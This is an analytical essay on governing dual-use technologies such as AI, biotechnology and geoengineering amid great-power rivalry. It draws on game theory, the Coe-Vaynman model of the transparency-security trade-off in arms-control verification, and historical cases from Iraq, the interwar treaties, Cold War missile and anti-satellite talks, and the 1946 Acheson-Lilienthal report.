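# Whether AI, Biotechnology and Geoengineering Can Be Governed Apart from Great-Power Rivalry

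## What it means to govern a technology apart from rivalry

Since the 1920s, diplomats, scientists and scholars have proposed putting certain technologies under international rules or bodies that rival powers would keep out of their disputes. *The Technocratic Legacies of International Organisations*, published by E-International Relations, recounts how British and American internationalists between 1920 and 1950 pressed states to hand first aviation and then atomic energy to international agencies. Similar proposals now exist for biotechnology, artificial intelligence (AI) and solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, most often with particles in the stratosphere. All of these proposals assume that states can compete hard over territory, trade and arms while cooperating on a technology that each finds both useful and dangerous.

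Great-power rivalry is the contest for security, wealth and influence among the strongest states, today chiefly the United States, China and Russia. Many observers doubt that technology can be kept out of it. *Why frontier technology governance is essential in an increasingly fragmented world* (Schive and Banin, 2025) warns that strategic rivalry could undermine the governance of new technologies. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) observes that realists, who see world politics mainly as a struggle for power, now commonly discuss AI in terms of an arms race.

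### Dual-use technologies

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. In AI, the software that guides a drone over a field of crops can also guide one to a target. Schive and Banin note that AI-powered drones have already changed the fighting in Ukraine. In biotechnology, gene editing combined with machine learning can help researchers develop medicines, but can also help someone create or modify a virus for use as a weapon. Solar geoengineering is less obviously dual-use. Aircraft that release reflective particles to cool the planet would serve a civilian purpose, but a government with such a fleet might try to use it to harm another country's climate. A rival that suffered a drought might suspect this even if it were untrue.

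Most proposals for governing a technology with both military and civilian uses try to treat the two differently, because a complete ban would deprive everyone of the technology's benefits and having no rules would leave the weapons unregulated. How well that works depends partly on how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which specialists call distinguishability.

### The security dilemma

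States often arm out of fear, without any wish to attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gave the standard definition of this problem, which is that much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. In his example, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet also threatened any country with a coast to raid or colonies to cut off. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, British ministers saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis agrees that the German navy was directed against Britain, but thinks the British overlooked how far their own navy already left German trade and colonies at Britain's mercy.

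In a simple game, two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain the military use of a technology or to arm with it. The table ranks the results for each state from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's result first in each pair.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is the order of preferences in the Stag Hunt, a game named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Both states like mutual restraint best, but A benefits from restraint only if B also shows restraint, and being the only unarmed state is the worst result. If A voices its doubts, B has more reason to expect A to arm, and so more reason to arm first. The problem remains even if A trusts B's present government, because no government can bind its successors.

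The Prisoner's Dilemma, a harsher game, swaps the top two results, so each state would most like to arm while the other restrains itself. If the states play only once, arming is the better choice whatever the other does, and both finish with 2 although mutual restraint would have given each 3. Jervis points out that this logic is weaker when the same players expect to meet repeatedly, since a state that cheats today may suffer for it later.

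He also holds that the fear of being exploited, the 1 in the table, drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. In the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, the two sides disagreed about this number, or how much it would hurt to come second. Opponents of a crash programme thought that the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters believed that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, adds that a state that fears falling behind may deploy autonomous weapons before it has tested them properly.

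### Relative gains

A deal can fail even when nobody cheats and both sides profit. A state's relative gain is how much more or less it gains than its rival. Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) made concern about relative gains central to the realist case against optimism about international institutions. In a passage quoted by Lieshout, Grieco predicts that a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its commitment if it believes its partners are gaining more, even if it would benefit greatly itself. The state's concern is security, because a partner may later use its extra strength against it.

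A state's concern with relative gains is usually written as U = V − k(W − V), where U is the value the state places on an agreement, V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how much it minds a gap between them. Suppose that an agreement to share civilian research would bring a gain of 5 to A and 8 to B. If A cares only about its own gain, k is zero and A signs. If k is 2, A values the agreement at 5 − 2 × 3, or −1, and refuses it, even though signing would have left A better off.

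The same formula can turn the Stag Hunt, the more cooperative of the two games, into a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though nothing about the technology has changed. With k at 1, mutual restraint in the table is still worth 4 to A, because there is no gap. But the value of arming alone rises from 3 to 5, since A also values B's weakness, and the value of being the only one unarmed falls from 1 to −1. Dual use makes a high k more likely, because a rival can turn civilian progress into military strength.

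Scholars disagree about how often this happens. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when more than two compete, because if state A turns down a deal with B and a third state accepts it, A falls behind both. Grieco replied in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal) that Snidal had used assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument instead of answering it. For dual-use technology, the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Snidal accepts that relative gains may shape cooperation where a few states matter most. That describes the Cold War contest over atomic weapons fairly well.

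### Three meanings of "apart from rivalry"

People who want to take a technology out of great-power rivalry may have in mind arrangements that require very different things of the rivals.

A civilian carve-out is a set of international rules that cover only the civilian uses of a technology and leave military uses to states. Governments concede comparatively little, since they accept common standards for companies, hospitals or power stations but keep their armed forces and secret laboratories exempt. But each state must still believe that the other's civilian programme does not feed its military one, which is difficult for some technologies. Trager, for instance, thinks it important to stop people from reprogramming commercial AI products into weapons. A carve-out can do real good against accidents or disease, but it does not change the choice between restraining and arming in the table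 above.

Under pooled control, an international body owns, runs or licenses the dangerous part of a technology. The best-known example is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Pooled control requires the largest concessions from states, because the leading state gives up its lead, the others give up the chance to catch up on their own, and all of them admit outsiders to sites they would rather keep closed. Inspectors who look closely enough to catch cheating may also learn secrets that an enemy could exploit, which is known as the transparency-security trade-off. States might still want such a scheme because, as Jervis argues, each player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would give up the power to defect if the others lost it too. The hard part is the transition, when one state has given up that power and the other has not.

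Compartmentalisation means continuing talks on one issue whatever happens in the rivals' other disputes. It concerns the conduct of diplomacy more than the content of the rules. A government that practises it does not walk out of talks on disease to protest against an invasion, or offer progress in them in exchange for a trade concession. The opposite is linkage, which makes progress on one issue depend on conduct in another. Linkage gives a state leverage when it holds something its rival wants, and voters may not see why their government should go on talking politely to an enemy. Leaders who compartmentalise give up that leverage in the hope that regular dealings will make cheating less tempting.

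An arrangement may need more than one of these. For example, a body with pooled control over a technology would not last long if its members stopped cooperating whenever they quarrelled.

### Mitrany's functionalism

The best-known argument that such separation is possible comes from David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist. He published his pamphlet *A Working Peace System* in 1943, when the League of Nations had failed and many British and American writers wanted to replace it with a federation of states. Mitrany disagreed. According to *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim, 2013), he thought that a federation would reproduce the faults of the state on a larger scale, and that legal pacts fail because governments care more about their immediate interests than about enforcing them.

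Mitrany proposed to begin with practical needs. People in every country wanted transport, food, health and work, and national borders often got in the way of providing them. He therefore argued that governments should set up a separate international agency for each task, with only the powers that task required. One might run railways and another might regulate fishing. States would continue to exist, and nobody would have to agree on a constitution first. Mitrany could point to working models such as the International Telegraph Union, founded in 1865, and the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874.

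P. G. Bock explains the longer step from better services to peace in his part of *International Integration*, an encyclopedia entry by Haas, Hanreider and colleagues. Functionalists, as Mitrany and his followers became known, believed that poverty and social distress were the basic causes of war and that people can separate technical activities from political ones. They expected success in one field to supply a model for the next, and experts and citizens to gradually give some of their loyalty to the international agencies. The agencies would coordinate with one another as needed, and a general political authority might eventually emerge, though functionalists left this last stage vague.

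Mitrany expected little conflict inside the agencies. He assumed that the nature of a task would settle how to carry it out, an idea he called technical self-determination. Theiler (2022), in *International functionalism and democracy*, reports that several critics find this naive and undemocratic, but thinks functionalism can do without the idea.

In *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance*, Metzl argues against tackling AI, engineered biology, climate change and nuclear weapons one at a time, because the same weakness in global governance underlies them all. But he still hopes to keep their governance separate from politics, and proposes a body under the United Nations with "depoliticized autonomy".

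### Who decides what is technical?

The standard objection is that states decide what counts as technical, and can change their minds. An agency may look harmless while little depends on it, but once its work affects wealth or security, governments step in to control it, reshape it or break it up. Some will have created it as a political instrument. Mitrany is open to this objection because, as Rosenboim notes, he never clearly defined "need" or "function". E-International Relations also describes how a technocratic frame has let officials present unequal interventions as purely expert decisions.

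Inis Claude, an American political scientist whom Bock treats as one of functionalism's more sophisticated critics, took the objection further. Claude argued that even if technical and political questions could be separated, states would put off welfare questions until they had settled their political disputes. Functional cooperation would grow only until some crisis stopped it. This is a difficulty for a theory of peace, because war would keep interrupting the cooperation meant to prevent it.

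Functionalists can reply that several of the nineteenth-century unions survived both world wars and kept working, and that Claude himself thought the League's functional agencies were the main redeeming feature of its history. Bock, in Haas and colleagues, gives a more careful reply. He grants that every international activity has political implications, but argues that an activity can proceed with a good deal of independence while governments see it as mainly technical, uncontroversial, or unimportant to their major political concerns.

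This saves functionalism for the post, but it is much less reassuring about weapons. If separation depends on governments not caring very much, a technology loses its protection as soon as generals take an interest in it. Ernst Haas, who revised Mitrany's theory in the 1950s and 1960s, found a related limit to "spill-over", his term for the tendency of cooperation on one task to create demands for cooperation on the next. In his part of the same entry, he judged that joint work on defence and armaments showed less spill-over than common markets did, and that it was not inevitable anywhere.

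### A test for the cases

Three questions help in judging any attempt to govern a dual-use technology apart from rivalry: whether the arrangement bound the strongest states, whether it survived a crisis between them, and whether it restrained military use of the technology.

An arrangement binds a strong state only if it stops that state from doing something it could and might otherwise do. A treaty that only weaker countries join does not meet this test, nor does one that lets powerful states continue as they were. Trager states the pessimistic view, "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful." United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons had recently supported this view. After eight years of talks, governments meeting in December 2021 barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion.

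The question about crises comes from Claude. Cooperation in calm years is weak evidence that governance is separate from rivalry, because the rivals have had no strong reason to break it off. If members stop sending data or admitting inspectors when relations turn bad, the arrangement has failed in the situation it was meant for, even if the organisation still exists.

Restraint of military use is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can observe what states would have built without the agreement. Trager makes this point about biological weapons, and a treaty can easily be credited with restraint that commanders would have chosen anyway. But leaving the question out would make success too easy to achieve. The postal and telegraph unions lasted through two world wars, but they never tried to restrict weapons.

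## Why inspecting dual-use technology is hard between rivals

A treaty that restricts weapons, unlike a postal treaty, gives each member a reason to check that the others comply. The means of checking are called verification. In the Stag Hunt described above, two states would both hold back if each could be sure the other would, and inspectors could in principle provide that assurance. But rivals seldom allow enough verification, because an inspector who can find a hidden weapon can also find other secrets.

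Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this transparency-security trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. Rivals could in theory negotiate the outcome their arms would have produced and save the money, yet in 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2% of its output, on armed forces. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state that is not cheating can prove it by giving its rival enough access. Their theory tries to explain why states refuse to give that access.

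### The Coe-Vaynman model

In the model, two states, A and B, divide something both want, such as influence over a region. A monitors and B may arm, though Coe and Vaynman get similar results when each side can do both. The game runs in short periods, each with the same steps.

1. A either takes hostile action against B, which ends the game, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing.
2. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leads to conflict.
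3. If B has accepted, it can invest in arms. The investment costs something and may fail, in which case B can try again later.
4. Before the next period, A may receive a sign that B has invested. Openness makes this more likely. A never receives a false alarm.

Hostile action includes sanctions, limited air strikes, support for a coup and building matching weapons, as well as invasion, because each burdens A to some degree and protects A's position against B.

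When B is open to inspection, A learns about more than B's arms. Inspectors at a military base might confirm that it holds no banned missiles and also notice where its defences are thin. Some inspectors may be spies, who can recruit agents or pick targets. In the model, such information can only help A or hurt B in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman justify this assumption by arguing that B would already have revealed anything that worked to its advantage.

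Without an agreement, B stays closed and arms, and A either tolerates this or responds. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman point out that B stays closed because openness would leave it weaker in a fight, not to conceal its arming, which A fully expects. The model assumes that arming is worth the cost to B, since otherwise nobody would need a treaty.

### When spying is enough

Under a deal, B agrees not to arm and A offers it a larger share in return. If A catches B cheating, both go back to behaving as they would have done without the deal. Suppose first that B admits no inspectors, so that A relies on satellites, agents and intercepted messages. The deal can hold if

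δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The letters k, V and W have different meanings here from the ones they had in the formula for relative gains.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | How much the states value the next period compared with this one, from 0 to 1 |
| λ | The chance that one period's investment gives B the new weapons |
| τ | The chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded |
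| S | The surplus: what the two states together gain from the deal, compared with having none |
| k | The cost to B of investing for one period |
| W | What conflict is worth to B once it has the new weapons |
| V | What B gets if the deal breaks down before it has them |

The right side of the inequality is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected benefit of getting the weapons minus the cost of trying. The left side is the penalty B risks. S is the most A can offer for good behaviour without being worse off than with no deal. B loses S if it gets the weapons, because A then sees them, or if its attempt fails but A detects it.

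With δ = 0.9, k = 0.15, S = 0.5 and W − V = 3, a 10% chance of success in each period gives B a temptation of −0.15 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 3, or 0.12. The penalty is 0.045 + 0.405τ, so A needs a detection chance of about 0.19 per period. If B's chance of success is 20%, the temptation rises to 0.39 and the penalty becomes 0.09 + 0.36τ, so A needs a detection chance of about 0.83. When B can arm twice as fast, A therefore needs more than four times the detection chance.

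Once B's chance of success passes about 22% in this example, even certain detection is not enough, because B is too likely to finish before A can react. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that each period is too short for much arming. That assumption is reasonable for battleships but harder to justify for a technology that a state could convert from civilian use in days.

Dual-use technology makes an arms control deal harder in two ways. Some civilian factories can quickly switch to making weapons, and civilian activity can look like arming, which makes real arming harder to detect. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar importance.

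### When A needs inspectors

If spying does not reveal enough, B can raise τ by allowing inspections. Coe and Vaynman show that if B had no other secrets to lose, some level of inspection would support a deal however strong B's temptation was, since both states would save the cost of arming and neither would be weaker than before.

The difficulty is that A may exploit what it learns. A deal with inspections must still deter cheating, and it must also meet a condition that caps how much B's openness may help A in a conflict. If X is what conflict is worth to A while B is open, the condition is

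1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right side is the value of everything in dispute over all periods, with each period worth 1. The left side adds what A could get by attacking with the benefit of the inspections to what B could get by throwing the inspectors out and starting to arm. The 1 at the start is there because B can break the deal only after accepting that period's offer. If the left side is greater than the right, no division of the total will keep both states in the deal.

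In the example, everything in dispute is worth 10. Suppose conflict now is worth 5.5 to A and 4 to B, and conflict once B has the new weapons would be worth 7 to B. These values fit the earlier figures for S and W − V. If B has a 10% chance of arming in each period, X can be at most 5.87, so inspections can improve A's prospects in a conflict by at most about 0.37. If the chance is 20%, the limit on X falls to 5.57, and inspections can improve A's prospects by only 0.07. A therefore needs more inspection when B is likely to arm sooner, but B can safely reveal less.

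How much an inspection gives away depends on what else the inspectors would see. A ban on making bomb material is easier to check than a ban on assembling bombs, because the material is made in a few large plants, while assembly takes little space and could happen at any of many military bases. It also depends on how open the country is. Inspectors visiting privately owned factories in a country with a free press will learn little that a rival could not have read, but the same visit in a closed state may reveal the condition of the army or quarrels within the government.

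### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although Saddam Hussein planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from outside the country. Iraq had concealed the progress of its nuclear work before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected.

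Only very intrusive inspections could have reassured the United States, and these threatened Saddam personally. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspectors who searched them would also learn how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and running his personal security. The United States was also helping his opponents to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, relying on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and had reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether a new request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites that could reveal how he was protected.

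Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about inspections is well supported. The claim about the war is less certain, because the American government was already trying to remove Saddam and might have wanted a war for other reasons.

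### The interwar years

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. The Washington (1922) and London (1930) naval treaties did not provide for inspections. They hardly needed any, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear about any new one. Small breaches of the tonnage limits might escape notice, but the Admiralty thought these unimportant.

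Aircraft were hard to limit because factories that made commercial planes could soon make bombers. Armies posed a similar problem because any country with conscription had trained reservists in civilian jobs. France insisted on inspections, chiefly to watch Germany, but Britain resisted them because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The Admiralty thought this acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. If the French found out, they might stop believing Britain's promise in the 1925 Locarno treaty to defend them against Germany. The United States feared that inspections would show Japan too much about American defences in the Philippines.

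Coe and Vaynman believe that inspections of land and air forces would have worked if states had accepted them, because the Allies had successfully supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe that experience less favourably. Germany had some 7,000 factories under Allied inspection, many of which could make both civilian and military goods. One firm, Rhein-Metall, produced artillery under cover of railway work. Inspectors struggled even in a defeated country that could not refuse them entry, so they would probably have found it harder still in France or Britain.

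### The Cold War

American and Soviet officials knew about the trade-off from the start. In a 1951 report on disarmament proposals, the CIA observed that more frequent and thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would expose more American secrets. Most of the agreements the two countries reached covered weapons that each could monitor on its own.

The main exception was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles. Satellites could not keep track of these missiles because they travelled on mobile launchers, often at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but Soviet leaders refused. American officials then decided that they could not accept such inspections either, because these would have let Soviet inspectors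 into plants that held stealth and radar technology.

The second round, from 1985 to 1987, succeeded after both sides came to see inspection as less dangerous. The Americans asked for access to only one production site and devised a sensor for its exit that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to cover up waste and incompetence. This is probably the best evidence for the theory because the weapons and the rivals were the same in both rounds, though the comparison is imperfect because the Soviet leadership had changed in between.

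Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases make up almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, after adjusting for inflation. They do not estimate how much of that spending inspections could have prevented, saying only that the trade-off probably explains a substantial portion of all failures to control arms.

### Distinguishability and integration

Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why a severe trade-off prevents agreement, but gives only general guidance on which technologies have one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe took up this question. They start by observing that nearly every technology is dual-use to some degree, including several that states have managed to limit. They think two properties matter.

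Distinguishability is how easily military use of a technology can be told from civilian use. It depends on whether the military version looks different, is developed differently and appears in different places, and on how long it takes to convert one version into the other. Warships have big guns and armour that merchant ships lack, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. The harder the two uses are to tell apart, the closer the monitoring has to be.

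Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Cheap technologies with many uses have high integration, which increases what an inspector can learn by accident. An inspector looking for armed drones at a drone factory may discover weaknesses in unarmed military drones that share the same parts. The inspector may also learn how many drones the country could build in a war, or see a power system that a foreign competitor would like to copy.

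Combining the two properties gives four groups.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Best prospects, with few obstacles to monitoring. Example: long-range rockets since 1970 | Close inspection necessary but often acceptable. Examples: nuclear and chemical technology |
| **High integration** | States rely on spying or on tightly restricted inspections. Examples: warships, aircraft | Worst prospects, the "dead zone". Examples: cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

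Inspection is easier when a technology is not closely integrated with a state's other military systems. A civilian nuclear reactor can look much like part of a weapons programme, but states have been willing to admit international inspectors because a tour of a power station reveals little about their tanks or aircraft.

To test the scheme, Vaynman and Volpe compiled a list of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons in the modern era. Some changed groups over time, which gives 29 episodes. For each episode, they rated the two properties and examined whether states had sought an agreement, what kind of monitoring it included and what had worried negotiators. They judged that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five neither support nor contradict it.

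This is an impressive score, but some of the predictions are easier to meet than others. When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart but it has few uses overall, the theory predicts "modest" prospects for an agreement. Both the chemical weapons treaty, with its intrusive inspections, and the failed rocket talks of the 1960s can therefore count as strong support. Motor vehicles also count as strong support because no agreement limits them, although the data include no attempt to reach one.

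Inspection became less of an obstacle to limiting long-range missiles once they were easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on these missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still left from well-known launch centres. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and in 1972 the two countries signed the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

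Coe and Vaynman attribute the same success to better spy satellites. The explanations are compatible, since satellites are most useful when there is a visible difference to photograph. But American satellites had already located the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, when analysts had difficulty telling the space programme from the military one. This suggests that the change in the rockets was important.

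### The anti-satellite weapons talks

In the 1960s satellites were few and had narrow purposes, and American intelligence agencies were good at working out what each Soviet one was for. An American report of 1966 concluded that hiding a programme for putting bombs in orbit would be extremely difficult. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could therefore ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections.

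During the 1970s, both properties that Vaynman and Volpe measure changed in ways that made inspection harder. Space stations and other manned craft became able to manoeuvre close to other objects and dock with them, and a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. Satellites also gained many more uses. Armed forces used them to find targets, navigate and gather intelligence, and companies began to sell satellite services for shipping and surveying.

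The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons, and all three failed. The Carter administration decided in 1978 to seek a verifiable ban, although its officials had privately acknowledged in August 1977 that verification would be extremely difficult because so many space systems built for other purposes could also serve as weapons. The talks soon ran into this problem when Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown. They feared it could attack their satellites or even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Americans refused to limit the Shuttle, replying that it was a civilian craft, but could not find a way for the Soviet side to confirm this. The Americans in turn suspected that Soviet satellites might carry hidden weapons.

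A second round in 1981 and 1982 also produced no agreement. When the Soviet Union pressed for limits again, George Shultz, the American secretary of state, rejected the idea because compliance would be hard to verify. The Reagan administration explained its reasons in a report to Congress in March 1984. It considered a comprehensive ban impossible to verify because some systems developed for other missions could destroy satellites. Inspections might help in principle, but the information they disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk" to American military forces and to civilian activities in space.

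By the third round, from 1987 to 1989, American officials were stressing the importance of on-site inspections but were still unwilling to accept what Soviet inspectors might see, and no agreement followed.

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a treaty on anti-satellite weapons even when their relations were good enough for missile treaties. Some historians blame the general state of relations, which grew much worse after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but the timing counts against this as a full explanation. The first talks had stalled before the invasion, and in June 1979 the two governments signed the second SALT agreement on missiles. During the third round, they were already carrying out the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had a detailed system of inspections.

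A government that does not want a ban can use verification as an excuse, so the Reagan report to Congress is weaker evidence than it looks. The Carter records are more convincing because that administration wanted an agreement and its officials raised the difficulty of verification among themselves.

### Biotechnology after 1953

According to Vaynman and Volpe, military uses of biotechnology have always been hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Dangerous microbes are invisible to the naked eye, and the research needed to defend against a pathogen is similar or even identical to the research needed to weaponise it. Most weapons programmes were small and were part of larger defensive ones. By the 1990s, even the production equipment had become small enough to hide easily.

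Biotechnology became harder to inspect as it spread into civilian industry. Before 1953 it had few civilian uses, but the discovery of the structure of DNA that year laid the basis for many more. Scientists learned to modify living organisms genetically in 1973, the first genetically engineered drug won American approval in 1982, and there were more than 125 such drugs by 2000. Inspectors looking for a weapons programme would now have to enter commercial laboratories full of valuable secrets. The armed forces had much less to lose from inspection, since biological weapons remained the work of small, isolated units.

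Chemical technology has the same ratings, with few military uses for the weapons and many civilian uses for the chemicals, yet Vaynman and Volpe put it in the group where agreement is possible. In their appendix, they explain this by comparing the two industries. By the 1990s chemical manufacturing was a mature business that governments already regulated closely, and its companies eventually accepted inspections. Biotechnology companies were still making discoveries they wanted to protect, and they strongly opposed inspections.

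This is plausible as history, but it weakens the test of the theory. When military and civilian integration differ, the theory does not predict which will matter more. Vaynman and Volpe decide from how industry and government behaved in the same negotiations the theory is supposed to explain.

### What the theory implies for AI

AI is not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe include only weapons and the vehicles or systems that deliver them, and leave out components, technologies that improve other equipment, support functions and means of production. In the appendix, they rate a few of the excluded items to show what difference this rule makes. They rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which puts them in the dead zone. No agreement limits either technology, so including them would have made the theory look stronger. But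 Vaynman and Volpe think this would be misleading, because states have had little to gain from mutual restraint in such technologies and have never seriously considered it.

In their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe predict that attempts to control AI will meet "insurmountable challenges". Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones from the outside, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. An inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to tell what it was for. States would be reluctant to give that access, because many of their weapons and commercial products will use the same methods. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments should instead set rules for how states use AI, since others can observe the effects. However, others could respond to a violation only after it had caused damage.

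This forecast extends the theory to a case outside the data, and "insurmountable" is too strong for the evidence. The dead zone contains only five episodes, and one produced a treaty.

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the scheme in more detail to foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. "GPT" here stands for general-purpose technology. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, agrees that these models are highly integrated and generally hard to distinguish, but argues that distinguishability varies between the stages of making and using them.

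Civilian and military AI are hardest to tell apart early in development, because developers can use the same data and algorithms for either purpose. The finished model fits into a fairly small file that is easy to move. Computing power is somewhat easier to track, and Hickey is among those who propose international checks on it. Developers can also repurpose a trained model inexpensively by training it further on specialised data. For example, they could adapt a model that helps doctors with diagnoses to sort casualties on a battlefield. Hickey expects the civilian and military versions to become harder to tell apart as models become more general.

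Inspection is easier when a model is part of a physical weapon, because missiles and aircraft have visible features and known ranges. Hickey therefore considers it more practical to limit the weapons that militaries combine with AI than to limit the models. This fits Vaynman and Volpe's finding that states have often managed to limit weapons with distinctive hardware. Such limits would not cover much of military AI, including systems for planning, intelligence and cyber attack. Inspectors would also struggle to confirm which model a covered weapon was running, because its owner could change the software after they left.

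Hickey also suggests a digital version of the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. States would test each other's models for dangerous abilities without learning how the developers built them. This would reveal very little about models that are already public. But a state whose military model could locate an enemy's mobile nuclear launchers would not want to share that test result. Hickey acknowledges that such exchanges would have to start between allies or in less sensitive areas.

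### How far the theory reaches

Vaynman and Volpe deliberately leave politics out by studying the effect of technology with "all else being equal", though they accept that the balance of power and domestic politics also affect whether states reach agreements. In their view, for example, China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up with the United States, whatever the technology. A good position in their table therefore means only that an agreement would be relatively easy to check if the rivals wanted one.

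The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a problem for the theory because it belongs to the group of technologies where the theory predicts that agreement is close to impossible. Vaynman and Volpe note that the convention has no inspections and that the Soviet Union violated it. They explain the signing partly by politics, since the United States had already decided to end its own biological weapons programme, saw little military value in such weapons, and assumed that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. That account is reasonable, but it implies that states will sometimes sign an agreement they cannot check. The theory is therefore better at predicting which agreements states can verify than which ones they will sign.

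A technology's place in the table can also change. Vaynman and Volpe hold the quality of monitoring constant to isolate the effect of technology, but inspection tools improve. The missile sensor of the 1980s shows that inspectors can use a well-designed device to settle one question while learning almost nothing else. Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to let states see more from outside, as satellites did. Hickey thinks AI could help by searching the huge amounts of data from satellites and other sensors, although it may also make false information easier to produce.

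Alternatively, a neutral body could inspect a state and report only whether it is complying. Coe and Vaynman note that this would remove the trade-off if both sides trusted the body to be impartial and to keep their secrets. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be neutral, but the United States reportedly infiltrated their teams.

Rivals could also make checking easier by giving up some civilian uses of a technology. If the great powers had banned all motor vehicles in the 1930s, for example, spies would not have had to tell army lorries from commercial ones. Coe and Vaynman mention this option in a footnote but leave it out of their model, because the cost to the economy might well have exceeded any saving on arms.

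## Atomic energy and Antarctica: two early attempts

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed taking atomic energy out of their rivalry but failed to agree. In 1959, with the Cold War still under way, they signed a treaty that kept Antarctica out of it. Both plans depended on foreign inspection, which the Soviet Union refused in 1946 but accepted in 1959.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

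In January 1946 the American secretary of state asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Another consultant was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. They published their conclusions as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

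The consultants first considered a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it. Making reactor fuel involves most of the steps needed to make a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out whether a lawful plant had an unlawful purpose. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and know the work as well as the operators did. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a dreary job. They also expected national plants to cause trouble even if everyone was honest at first, because a government that suspected its neighbour would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

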